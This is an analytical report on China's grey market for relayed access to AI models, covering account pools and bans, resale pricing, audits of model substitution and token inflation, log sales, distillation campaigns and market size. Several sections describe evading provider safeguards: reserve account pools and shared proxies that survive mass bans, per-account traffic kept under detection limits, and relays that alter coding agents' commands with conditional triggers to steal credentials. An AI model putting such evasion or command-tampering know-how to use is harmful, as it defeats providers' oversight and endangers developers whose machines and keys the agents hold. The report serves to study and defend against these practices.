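In the model, a pool of 20,000 accounts with a mean life of 30 days loses about 667 accounts a day, or 28 an hour. Customers would barely notice these closures. A customer whose requests all go through one account has roughly a 3% chance of losing it on any given day, and if that happens, the relay moves the customer to another account. The remaining accounts take on slightly more work until replacements arrive.

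Now suppose the provider waits, links 10,000 of the accounts to one another and closes them all in the same hour. The pool ordinarily loses that many accounts over 15 days, but losing them all at once halves its capacity. Whether customers notice depends on the relay's spare capacity. If customers normally use 60% of what the pool can carry, the relay needs 12,000 accounts to serve them, so it could lose 8,000 at once without turning anyone away. With only 10,000 left, one request in six waits or fails.

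If the operator keeps buying 667 accounts a day and keeps losing the surviving accounts at the usual rate, the pool takes about a week to get back to 12,000. An operator who can buy 2,000 accounts from a merchant's stock recovers in a day. A mass ban therefore does the most damage when it also reaches the merchants' unsold accounts. If nine in ten of those already don't work when sold, as happened after Twitter's mass suspension, an operator who needs 2,000 working accounts has to buy 20,000.

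Spare capacity protects the operator against a mass ban, but it is expensive. In a pool that uses 60% of its capacity, an account that could earn $1 a day earns 60 cents on average, so a $5 account takes more than eight days to pay for itself instead of five. The threat of a mass ban therefore raises the operator's costs even in months without one.

A second pool on another route offers stronger protection, as long as the two fail independently. If each has a 2% chance of being down on a given day, both will be down on the same day once in 2,500 days on average. This no longer holds if both pools get their accounts from the same merchant, pay with the same batch of cards or connect through the same network addresses, because one discovery could then expose both.

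### Alibaba's two pools

The best public test of this reasoning is Alibaba's alleged move from a banned pool of nearly 5,000 accounts to a second pool that it partly shared with DeepSeek and Xiaomi. According to Anthropic, the traffic moved "quickly" after the ban. Accounts in the first pool used residential proxies (services that send traffic through home internet connections), disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. The campaign was the largest distillation effort Anthropic had measured.

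An earlier accusation allows a rough estimate of how fast accounts were replaced, but the estimate depends on how many were in use at once. In a letter of 10 June to two US senators, reported by TweakTown (2026), Anthropic counted nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaign over the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June. If about 5,000 were in use at any one time, the other 20,000 were replacements, added at about 440 a day, and each account lasted about 11 days on average. If most of the 25,000 existed at the same time, they could have lasted much longer. Anthropic has not published the dates on which it closed them, so either is possible.

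On both readings, ordinary replacement is too slow to explain the quick move. If accounts last 11 days on average, a pool of 5,000 adds about 450 a day. A week after losing every account, it would be less than half rebuilt, or only a fifth rebuilt if accounts last 30 days on average. Unless merchants delivered thousands of accounts at once, the traffic must have gone to accounts that were already working. Alibaba's campaign survived a mass ban because it had a second supply of accounts ready, much as the biology platform's users had a second route.

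The proxy network may have been able to afford that reserve because it also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Several thousand idle accounts would be costly to maintain for one customer. A network that already serves several laboratories can cover that cost by using the accounts for their ordinary traffic, and still take on another customer's traffic when necessary. But sharing accounts also creates a weakness. An investigator who follows Alibaba's traffic into the second pool also finds accounts that DeepSeek and Xiaomi depend on, and banning those accounts could interrupt service to all three.

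Shared proxies can link a new account to a banned operation. In a smaller case, Anthropic examined an account that someone had created from a random email address shortly before using it. Anthropic found that the account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used.

The effect of the ban on the first pool is harder to judge. Anthropic does not report the size of the second pool, how many of its accounts the laboratories shared, how long the move took, or whether Alibaba's traffic dropped during it. The description would fit a campaign that lost half its volume for several days as well as one that lost nothing. Even a brief interruption might also have forced the operators to pay more to get accounts quickly.

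Anthropic says it attributes suspicious activity to an organisation and then acts against everything linked to it, instead of banning proxy accounts one by one. When several laboratories rent from the same network, banning everything linked to the supplier may remove more accounts than banning everything linked to one customer. To stop Alibaba's traffic, Anthropic would probably have had to close both pools at the same time. It would have had to leave the first pool running while it looked for the second, and Alibaba would have kept collecting Claude's answers in the meantime.

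## How access can be resold below the official price

A relay's operator has to pay for replacement accounts, and often for a reserve of idle ones, yet many relays charge far less than the provider does. Cheap accounts cover part of the difference, and the operator can make up the rest by giving customers less than they paid for or by selling records of their prompts.

### What customers pay

Relays in China usually charge 1 yuan for usage that would cost $1 at the provider's official rates, according to Qian. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is 14 cents, a discount of 86%. The service that ran on free cloud credit charged 5 to 15 cents for the same amount of use, and Okta found that grey-market sellers generally offer 70–90% off subscription prices.

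Matt Lenhard, who investigated the trade for Vectoral, found a much lower offer of $3,333 of credit for 425 yuan, or about $61. That is 1.8 cents per dollar of credit, a discount of 98%. Summaries of this market sometimes mix the two currencies, and reading both figures as dollars gives a price of about 13 cents, close to Qian's. The real discount may be smaller than 98%, because the relay can set its rates so that a dollar of its credit buys less than a dollar paid to the provider. The offer may also be unusual. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* that Lenhard's main source was a thread on a Chinese-language forum.

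Some sellers charge by the request, with plans that Okta describes as limiting the number of requests but not the tokens used in each one. A coding request with 100,000 tokens of context costs the customer the same as a one-line question, so the heaviest users get the largest discount and cost the operator the most.

Other relays give no discount. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports one that sold GPT-5 at its official price and Gemini 2.0 Flash at about seven times its official price. Customers who have no foreign card and no other way to get access may accept these prices.

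### Three sources of income

Chinese developers describe the business as "one fish, three meals" (一鱼三吃), Qian reports. The first meal is the markup on access that the operator got cheaply. The second is model substitution, which means answering with a cheaper model than the customer paid for, together with inflated token counts. The third is the sale of the logs, the stored requests and answers. A short formula shows how these sources combine, apart from inflated counts:

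profit = p − (1 − s)c − s·c′ + d

All amounts are per dollar of usage at list price. The customer pays p. The operator spends c to supply the real model and c′ to supply the substitute, which it uses for a share s of the usage. The logs are worth d. The formula leaves out servers, payment fees and customer support.

The cost c is the price of an account divided by the list-price value of the usage it delivers before it closes, so c depends on how long accounts last. If a $200 subscription delivers $1,000 of usage, c is 0.20. If the provider bans the account after a third of that usage, c rises to 0.60.

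Suppose a relay charges 1 yuan per dollar of usage, so p is 0.14, while c is 0.20, c′ is 0.02 and the relay earns nothing from logs. These costs are illustrative, because operators don't publish theirs. If the relay always supplies the real model, it loses 6 cents on every dollar of usage. If it substitutes the cheaper model half the time, it earns 3 cents. The table shows the profit in cents for this case and two others.

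| Share answered by the substitute | Price 14 cents, real model costs 20 | Price 14 cents, real model costs 5 | Price 1.8 cents, real model costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 9 | −18.2 |
| One third | 0 | 10 | −12.2 |
| Half | 3 | 10.5 | −9.2 |
| All | 12 | 12 | −0.2 |

The middle column suggests that a relay with cheap enough accounts can supply the real model at 5% or 10% of the official price and still make money without selling logs, although Qian argues that prices this low require selling them. The service that ran on cloud credit may be an example. At its prices, an account with $200 of credit brings in $10 to $30, so the operator profits if the account costs less than that and all its credit gets used.

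The offer Lenhard found is harder to explain. At 1.8 cents, even a relay that never supplied the real model would lose a little money on these assumptions, so the operator must have had access that cost almost nothing, another source of income, or customers who never spent their credit. In his summary of the investigation, Willison mentions several nearly free sources of access, including companies' unprotected support chatbots and "chargeback attacks", in which a buyer pays by card and then has the payment reversed. It is also plausible that customers left credit unspent, since relays often close and an anonymous seller is unlikely to refund them. Of the 17 services Zhang and colleagues identified, four had shut down by the time they wrote.

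The formula also suggests that bans may first affect customers by making their answers worse. If bans raise c from 0.20 to 0.30 and competition keeps the price at 14 cents, the relay has to substitute 57% of its usage to break even, compared with 33% before. Anyone watching only the advertised price would think the provider's enforcement had no effect.

### Does the customer get the model on the label?

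When a relay fails at a difficult task, customers often suspect substitution and call the result "dumbed-down" (降智). Qian notes that they have no reliable way to prove it. As evidence that the practice is widespread, she cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. The researchers identified 17 services by searching the published code of academic papers for relay addresses, but they tested only three of them, between September and December 2025. Qian describes this as an audit of 17 services.

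Researchers bought access to eight models from each of three proxy services and compared the 24 combinations with the official versions. One test used a fingerprinting tool, which sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. The model sold as GPT-5 by two services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and the third service's GPT-4o-mini most resembled the even smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

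False alarms can't easily explain 11 mismatches out of 24. When the researchers tested the tool on systems they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 checks would produce less than one false alarm on average. Cost-cutting doesn't explain all 11 either. In four cases, the tool matched the service to a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Only six matches were to a clearly weaker model. The two GPT-5 cases are also puzzling, because those services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. Perhaps the services substituted another model for only some requests, or the tool detected a real difference but misidentified the model.

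In the most quoted result, from a separate test on medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly, while the versions sold by the three services averaged about 37%. Qian presents this as a sign of model swapping, but the fingerprints at all three services matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have supplied the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. That would still cheat the customer, and it fits the formula as a cheaper substitute. But the three services' almost identical scores could also mean that they shared a supplier or a technical fault.

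The audit helps explain why customers notice problems only on hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B directly and found that it scored 42.93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, nearly as high as GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. A customer who asked only science questions might therefore never have noticed a difference. On the mathematics competition, however, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33%, while GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

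A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested more services and newer models. It covered 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it could usually answer and cheaper models often could not, then asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave results significantly different from the official API's for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. In the worst case, the model that a low-price relay sold as Opus 5 was correct 41% of the time, compared with 100% for the official model.

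If price made no difference, a gap as large as seven to two would still arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link between price and quality is suggestive but not firm. Zhang and colleagues found no link, but they had only three sellers and so were unlikely to find one. Wu and colleagues also required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, which excludes much of the trade in China. Their low-price group included any relay more than 5% below the official price.

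A low score doesn't prove substitution either. In a pilot, Opus's score rose from 6 out of 40 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusing, so a relay that adds its own instructions can make the real model look much worse. Other results are harder to explain this way. One relay that charged the official price passed the first round of tests but failed a second, 11 to 18 days later. Some of its answers stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same questions were correct. Customers would see this mix if the relay sent part of its traffic to an older model.

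Partial substitution is also the hardest kind to detect. Wu and colleagues mixed real answers from Astra with answers from cheaper models and checked how often their test detected the substitution.

| Share of Astra's answers replaced | Detected when the substitute was Claude Haiku 4.5 | Detected when the substitute was GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 77.7% |
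| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The relay in the first example breaks even when it uses a cheaper model for a third of its usage. If that model were Luna, a related model from the same company, the relay's chance of failing this test could be anywhere from close to zero to more than half. These detection rates are probably too high, because the researchers selected their questions using the same cheaper models they were testing. An operator who recognised the test could also send those questions to the real model. Zhang and colleagues found relays that displayed "model verification passed" badges, which are weak evidence if the operator can tell when someone is checking.

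### Tokens the customer did not send

A relay can also raise its income by reporting more tokens than the customer used. The advertised price per token stays the same, so the customer sees only a larger bill. In the first example, where honest service costs 20 cents and brings in 14, the operator would break even if it overstated usage by 43%.

Wu and colleagues sent identical requests through relays and official APIs and compared the reported token counts. Five of the 20 relays reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 extra input tokens per request. For one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens while three relays counted about 4,400, most of them at the reduced rate for cached text. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal rate, those relays would charge about 17 times as much as the official API for the input. The same surplus would add only about 4% to the token count of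 a coding request with 100,000 tokens of context, so it raises bills proportionally more for people who ask short questions.

The extra tokens may be real, for example if the relay adds hidden instructions to every request. The provider then charges the operator for them, so the surplus may bring little or no profit. If the operator invents the tokens, the whole charge for them is profit. Wu and colleagues could not tell which was happening, but at one relay they compared the bill with the account balance and confirmed that the customer paid for the surplus. All five relays with large surpluses also gave significantly different answers from the official models in both rounds of testing, so their customers may be paying for more tokens and getting worse answers.

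### Altered commands and stolen credentials

Some operators attack their customers as well as overcharging them. They can do this through coding agents, programs that let a model carry out work step by step by running the commands in its answers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that these commands have the same permissions on the computer as the developer. A relay that changes one command can therefore install software or copy files, while the rest of the answer looks normal.

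In *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 428 relays for this behaviour. They bought access to 28 through Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and independent online shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Two relays used triggers to evade detection, for example by attacking only under certain conditions. Seventeen relays used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and another drained cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) counts 18 relays that abused credentials, presumably by adding the wallet theft to the 17.

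About 2% of the relays inserted code and 4% abused credentials. The true rates could be higher, since a relay that attacks selectively can behave normally during a test. Only one of the 28 paid relays was malicious, which is too small a number to show whether paying makes a customer safer. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers from their relays, but their requests contained no secrets and they ran none of the commands, so they might have missed attacks triggered only by a valuable target.

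Even an honest operator can expose customers. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key and set up poorly secured relays as decoys to see whether other relays would use them. Strangers generated 100 million tokens with the leaked key. The decoys handled 2 billion billed tokens and received 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 sessions, the agent was running without asking its user to approve commands. An attacker who set the same trap could have read that data and sent back harmful commands, and the relay's operator might never have known.

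### Are the logs for sale?

Logs from coding agents are attractive training data because, as Qian points out, they contain real engineering problems, the surrounding code, the model's steps and often an answer that a person has checked. A company could use them for distillation without sending any requests to Claude. Several Chinese developers told her that proxy services offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Others warned that leaked conversations could lead to fraud or blackmail.

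Qian first writes that whether operators systematically collect and sell logs, and to whom, "remains unverified", but later in the same article she states that data from relays "demonstrably" enters downstream markets. Her evidence supports only the first statement. It consists of developers' assertions and several public datasets of Claude's reasoning, whose origin nobody has explained and which could have come from someone's own account. Okta also describes logs as a source of income, but it cites Qian's article for this, so it adds no independent support.

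In September 2026, four months after Qian's article, Anthropic alleged more specifically that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had trained models on transcripts of Claude conversations bought from data vendors. Anthropic says the vendors got the transcripts from intermediaries, such as third-party apps and routing services, that had recorded users' conversations and sold them. It does not explain how it learned this, but it also says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software, so Anthropic may have seen evidence in those requests. If the allegation is true, transcripts have at least one buyer. Anthropic does not name the vendors or give a price or quantity, and an app that records its users' conversations is not necessarily a relay.

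Anthropic alleges that MiniMax secretly owns a proxy service and uses it to collect transcripts for itself rather than to sell them. It infers this motive mainly from the lack of Chinese models on the service. That is weak evidence by itself, because customers in China can buy Chinese models directly, so a relay has little reason to offer them. The hidden ownership is stronger evidence, if Anthropic is right about it. Anthropic had already accused MiniMax in February of distilling Claude, so MiniMax would have a use for the transcripts, and it could get them from its own relay without paying a vendor.

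Anthropic also describes substitution in the opposite direction. It says that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days to send Claude nearly 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to extract Claude's reasoning for training. It may also have wanted to impress customers with better answers, but the case suggests that a laboratory will go to considerable trouble to get Claude's responses to real users' problems.

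None of these cases gives a figure for d, the value of the logs in the formula. In the first example, the logs would have to bring in 6 cents per dollar of list-price usage for the relay to break even while always supplying the real model. A laboratory that only wanted Claude's answers could get new ones through a relay for 14 cents, so it would have little reason to pay more for old ones. It might pay more for logs of real programmers' work, because their problems and corrections are hard to imitate. The operator can also sell the same logs several times, and three buyers paying 2 cents each would cover the loss.

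Selling logs partly conflicts with substitution. A buyer who wants Claude's answers has no use for a cheaper model's, so honest logs bring in d only on the share of usage that Claude handled. With the costs in the first example, substitution saves 18 cents per dollar of usage but gives up the value of the log. An operator who could sell logs for more than 18 cents per dollar of usage would earn more by always supplying the real model, unless the operator also cheats the log buyers. The operator of a relay that passes every test of its answers may therefore have the strongest incentive to keep copies of them.

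## How large the market is and who buys

Relay operators don't publish their sales, and most customers have no reason to disclose their purchases. Outsiders have had to measure what they can see, mainly servers on the open internet, the traffic through them, and cryptocurrency payments.

### Counting relays

The largest measurement comes from Team Cymru, a US company that sells data about internet traffic to security teams. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the number later grew to more than 80,000. Such scans usually contact servers across the internet and look for replies typical of particular software.

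Of the first 10,867 relays, 10,809 (99.5%) ran one of two related programs, both published by the same developer. Nearly everyone in the trade may use these programs, but a scan that recognises relays by their software would give the same result, because it would miss relays whose operators wrote their own. It could also miss relays that sit behind another company's servers, and at least one company runs a content delivery network (a set of servers that stand between a website and its visitors) built for relay traffic. The true number of relays could therefore be higher.

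The number of businesses is probably much lower than the number of relays, since one service can run many servers. Some relays aren't businesses. Qian notes that some Chinese developers have built their own to avoid handing their data to an operator, and have published instructions for others. She also describes many small projects that come and go. If the 80,000 is a running total, it includes relays that have since closed, and its growth from 10,867 may be due more to longer searching than to a growing market.

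Some relays sell Chinese models as well as US ones. Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks* covers a June 2026 warning from China's Ministry of State Security about "AI relay platforms". The ministry describes them as offering both Chinese and foreign models through a single service, at low prices and with Chinese payment methods, so a customer of such a platform may never send a request to Claude.

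The scan gives better evidence of how the trade is organised. The relays were on 457 different networks, and the largest host had only about 11% of them, or roughly 1,200. The more popular of the two programs lists 26 commercial sponsors, of which 15 sell access to models through relays, 7 sell residential proxies and 2 sell accounts. This list is a different kind of evidence that supports Qian's account of the division of labour.

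### Traffic through one cluster

Team Cymru also examined a cluster of relays on servers rented from a few US hosting companies. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 network addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays in the cluster, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7.

That is about 13 addresses per relay, and each address uploaded 3.5 gigabytes on average. English text takes up roughly four bytes per token, so a coding request with 100,000 tokens of context is about 400 kilobytes. At that size, the average address would have sent about 1,100 requests a day. One programmer could send that many by running several coding agents all day, but it is a very high average for 4,000 people. Some addresses probably carry a whole office's traffic or belong to resellers with their own customers. Some of the traffic may also be images, or have nothing to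 do with AI.

Team Cymru saw 17 relays send traffic straight to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and received about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. If these relays belong to the same cluster, those 81 gigabytes are only 0.6% of the 14 terabytes that the cluster's customers uploaded. The rest may have gone to other providers, cloud platforms or further relays, so the 14 terabytes is not a reliable measure of Claude use.

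### What a ratio of 58 to 1 can mean

Markovic reports that the volume sent to Anthropic could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but the researchers could not confirm distillation because they could not see the prompts or answers. The ratio of sent to received traffic is weak evidence of distillation, because ordinary coding agents also send far more than they receive.

An agent sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose a session starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step, the model writes 500 tokens and the agent adds 1,500 tokens of results, such as a file or test output, so the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens.

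| Steps completed | Total tokens sent | Total tokens received | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 500 | 40 to 1 |
| 10 | 290,000 | 5,000 | 58 to 1 |
| 40 | 2,360,000 | 20,000 | 118 to 1 |

The exact match after ten steps comes from the round numbers chosen here, but ratios of about this size are normal for such a session. Prompt caching doesn't change these ratios, because the agent still has to send the repeated text.

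Distillation has no typical ratio of tokens sent to tokens received. A laboratory that asks short questions and collects long explanations receives more than it sends, the opposite of what Team Cymru saw. A 200-token question with a 2,000-token answer, for example, gives a ratio of 1 to 10. But a laboratory that records how Claude works through programming tasks runs the same kind of agent as a programmer and produces the same traffic. A laboratory that uses Claude to grade another model's long answers also sends a lot of text and gets back little more than a score.

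Team Cymru measured bytes rather than tokens, which further complicates the comparison. When a model's answer arrives a few words at a time, each piece comes with formatting that can take up much more space than the words. A session's ratio of input to output can therefore be much lower in bytes than in tokens, depending on how the answers are sent and whether the software compresses them. This may partly explain why the cluster's customers uploaded only twice as much as they downloaded.

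An investigator would need to read the requests to tell a laboratory from a group of programmers, or at least know how repetitive the requests were and whether they followed working hours. The provider has the requests, but a company watching the network from outside can see only their size, timing and destination.

### Payments and product launches

Chainalysis surveyed 100 proxy services and reported in November 2026 that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins such as USDT, which is pegged to the dollar. Even if the 100 were a random sample, the true share could be between about 30% and 50%. The estimate could be further off if the survey mainly covered services that are easy for a foreign investigator to find, since a service that sells only to people in China can take payment through WeChat and Alipay instead.

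The 40% is the share of surveyed services that accept cryptocurrency, but the headline of 方's Taiwanese report misstates it as a share of transactions. A relay may accept cryptocurrency and still take nearly all its money through Alipay, so the survey doesn't show how much of the trade's revenue passes through channels that Chainalysis can trace.

Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise above normal in the days after a US company launches a new model. It suggests that buyers want quick access to the new capabilities, but says its data can't confirm this. The explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the buyers. A laboratory that wants to copy a new model would pay for access in the first week, and so would thousands of programmers who had read about it. Relay operators might also be buying accounts before an expected rise in demand.

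Payment sizes could help distinguish these cases. A few large transfers would suggest laboratories or operators buying stock, while many small ones would suggest individual users. But a reseller buying for hundreds of students could look like one large customer.

### From relays to customers and revenue

The number of customers cannot reliably be estimated by multiplying the number of relays by a typical number of customers per relay, because the result depends almost entirely on which relays one takes as typical. If each of the 80,000 relays had 13 customers, like the average number of addresses in Team Cymru's cluster, the market would have about a million customers. If each had 872, the number of active users that Okta found on one service's open status page, it would have about 70 million, which is not believable for a product used mainly by programmers.

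Neither figure is a sound basis for the calculation. Team Cymru chose its cluster for closer study, so the cluster may be busier than most. Counting addresses is also a poor way to count people, because a whole office can share one address and a single user's address may change several times in a week. A customer may also use two or three relays to compare prices or to have a spare. Okta's figure is for a whole service, which may run on several servers, and that service happened to leave its page open.

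Revenue is even harder to estimate. If all 14 terabytes uploaded in the cluster were English text for a model with a list price of $5 per million input tokens, they would amount to about 3.5 trillion tokens, worth $17.5 million at list price. At the usual resale price of 14 cents on the dollar, customers would have paid about $2.5 million in eight days. If almost all the text came from the cache, at a tenth of the price, they would have paid about $250,000. A cheaper model would lower these figures, and charges for the answers would raise them. Revenue estimates based on traffic volume alone therefore vary at least tenfold, even for these 304 relays.

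The six tenants in The Information's report from Beijing are more concrete but even narrower evidence. They indicate only that some resellers earn enough to rent an office.

Qian notes that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026. She calls this "surprising", in quotation marks, implying that some of those users are really in China. Blaze Media's *America's adversaries are using top American tech* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's allegations, offers some support: it reports that the accounts through which Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude were mostly in Singapore and Japan. But Singapore is also a wealthy city with many technology firms, which could explain its heavy use. Traffic through the US cluster would also look American, so the Singapore figure could either overstate or understate demand from China.

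### Laboratories or ordinary developers?

The White House memo of April 2026 and Anthropic's public statements focus on laboratories that use proxy accounts to copy US models. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that executives from both OpenAI and Anthropic have told a US House committee that they detected hostile distillation from China on their platforms. Both companies have a commercial interest in stopping it, but reports from two providers with separate records are stronger evidence than a report from one.

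Qian thinks the laboratories are a small part of the market, partly because sellers advertise openly on Taobao, Telegram and other public sites. A student might look for a bargain there, but a laboratory buying thousands of accounts would have little reason to. Qian also points to cost. AI tools now use many more tokens because they carry out whole tasks, and Qian describes Chinese developers, university groups and companies as short of capital, so they would want a discount even if Anthropic lifted its ban.

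Team Cymru's findings give her some independent support. The latest version of the most common relay program includes user management and a separate bill for each user. A laboratory with its own pool has little need to send itself bills, whereas a shop with many small customers can't do without them. The Chinese ministry's warning points the same way. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, describes it as advice to developers, and the ministry would hardly need to issue a public warning about a service that only a few laboratories used. (It also has its own reasons to discourage people from sending Chinese data abroad, so it may exaggerate the trade's popularity.)

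Lawfare also describes the distillation campaigns as an offshoot of a grey market that serves paying customers in mainland China. But it appears to draw on Qian's research, so it adds little independent evidence. Qian does not count the buyers or estimate the laboratories' share.

Separating customers from traffic resolves part of the disagreement. A laboratory is one customer, but it can send as many requests as thousands of ordinary customers. Blaze Media quotes Anthropic's figure of more than 12.1 million exchanges attributable to DeepSeek over 14 days in July 2026, or about 864,000 a day. If an ordinary customer sends 100 requests a day, DeepSeek was sending as many as 8,640 ordinary customers. Its share of the market's traffic depends on how many ordinary customers there are. The table assumes that all of DeepSeek's requests went through proxy services and leaves out other laboratories.

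| Ordinary customers | Their requests per day | DeepSeek's share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 46% |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 8% |
| 1 million | 100 million | 0.9% |

In every row, ordinary users make up more than 99.9% of customers, as Qian would expect. But in the first row one laboratory accounts for almost half the traffic, so a provider looking at its own records would naturally see distillation as the main problem. The available measurements aren't enough to determine which row is closest to the truth.

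The mix of buyers may also vary between providers and between pools. Anthropic has the strictest rules, and Qian says its models are especially popular with Chinese programmers, so ordinary blocked users may make up an unusually large share of those who buy access to its models through proxies. Some pools could mainly serve laboratories even if thousands of small relays have never had a laboratory as a customer.

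### Fraudsters among the customers

Criminals also buy access through proxy services, though neither side of this dispute says much about them. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several operations, including a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. Anthropic ties most of that operation's accounts to proxy networks.

The fraudsters would have reason to pay for anonymity and a supply of replacement accounts even in a country where Anthropic sells Claude openly, so some of the demand for proxies would remain without the regional restrictions. However, the link between their accounts and a proxy network has more than one possible explanation. They may have bought access through a relay, or they may have bought accounts from a merchant who also supplies relays.

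One case also can't show how common such customers are. Anthropic states that the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. Its investigators look for harm, so they have no reason to report on a programmer who uses a relay to fix a bug. Their cases can prove that laboratories and fraudsters use proxy networks, but a collection of them will always make customers look more dangerous than they are on average.

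Qian's method probably has the opposite bias, because ordinary developers with little to hide are more likely to discuss relays on public forums or informally with a researcher than a laboratory's purchasing staff or a fraud ring would be.

Proxy services serve more than a few laboratories. Even Anthropic's own cases include a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers and a platform for life scientists. Qian's claim that most customers are ordinary users is also reasonable, because it would take an extraordinary number of laboratories to outnumber them. But no published figure shows who sends most of the traffic, and the number of customers is a poor measure of harm, since one fraud ring may do more damage than thousands of students.

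After closing a network, a provider could take a random sample of the network's requests and publish the proportions that looked like distillation, fraud and ordinary work. This would help show who buys access without naming anyone. Anthropic has not published these proportions for the network of 20,000 accounts.

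## Why account pools are hard to detect

A proxy service keeps its customers only as long as the AI provider fails to find most of the service's accounts. Outsiders hear only about the pools that providers caught, so the published cases probably make detection look easier than it is. Even in those cases, many of the accounts did little that would have looked odd on its own.

### The campaigns Anthropic has disclosed

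Anthropic published figures for three distillation campaigns in February 2026 and for five more in September. An exchange is presumably one request and its answer.

| Laboratory | Disclosed | Exchanges | Accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Not published | Not published |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | "Hundreds" | Not published |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Not published | Not published |
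| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one pool; second pool not published | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | September | Over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day stretch | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | September | Over 12.1 million | Not published | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | September | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day stretch | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
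| Xiaomi | September | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

For February, Anthropic gave only a combined total of about 24,000 accounts. Since Moonshot had "hundreds", its accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, while DeepSeek's and MiniMax's averaged about 570. Neither average can be converted into a daily rate without dates. The September report also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no counts for them. In *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, Stan (2026) adds up the September figures to roughly 190 million exchanges, about four-fifths of them Alibaba's.

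Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges rose steeply between two disclosures. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, or 640,000 a day, in its June letter to US lawmakers. If the later total of 151 million includes the same traffic, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Alibaba's traffic may have more than tripled after Anthropic identified the campaign, or Anthropic may have missed much of the traffic when it described the campaign to senators in June.

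### How much traffic each account carried

A simple way to look for pools is to investigate or block any account that sends more than a set number of requests a day. This works only if the operator sends a lot of traffic through each account. Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges often cover different periods, but in five sets of figures the periods match closely enough to calculate a daily average per account.

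At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Anthropic, or about 860 per account per day. Xiaomi sent 400,000 exchanges from 1,500 accounts over 20 days, or about 13 per account per day. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about 6 per account per day.

The other two averages are less certain. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in which Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning it had collected. If all of these exchanges went through the 273 accounts during the same ten days, each account averaged about 280 a day. The June letter's figures for Alibaba, which cover nearly 25,000 accounts over 45 days, give about 26 exchanges per account per day.

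| Traffic | Average per account per day | Limit of 500 | Limit of 100 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | 860 | Over | Over | Over |
| Zhipu, cleaning reasoning | 280 | Under | Over | Over |
| Alibaba, June letter | 26 | Under | Under | Over |
| Xiaomi | 13 | Under | Under | Under |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 6 | Under | Under | Under |

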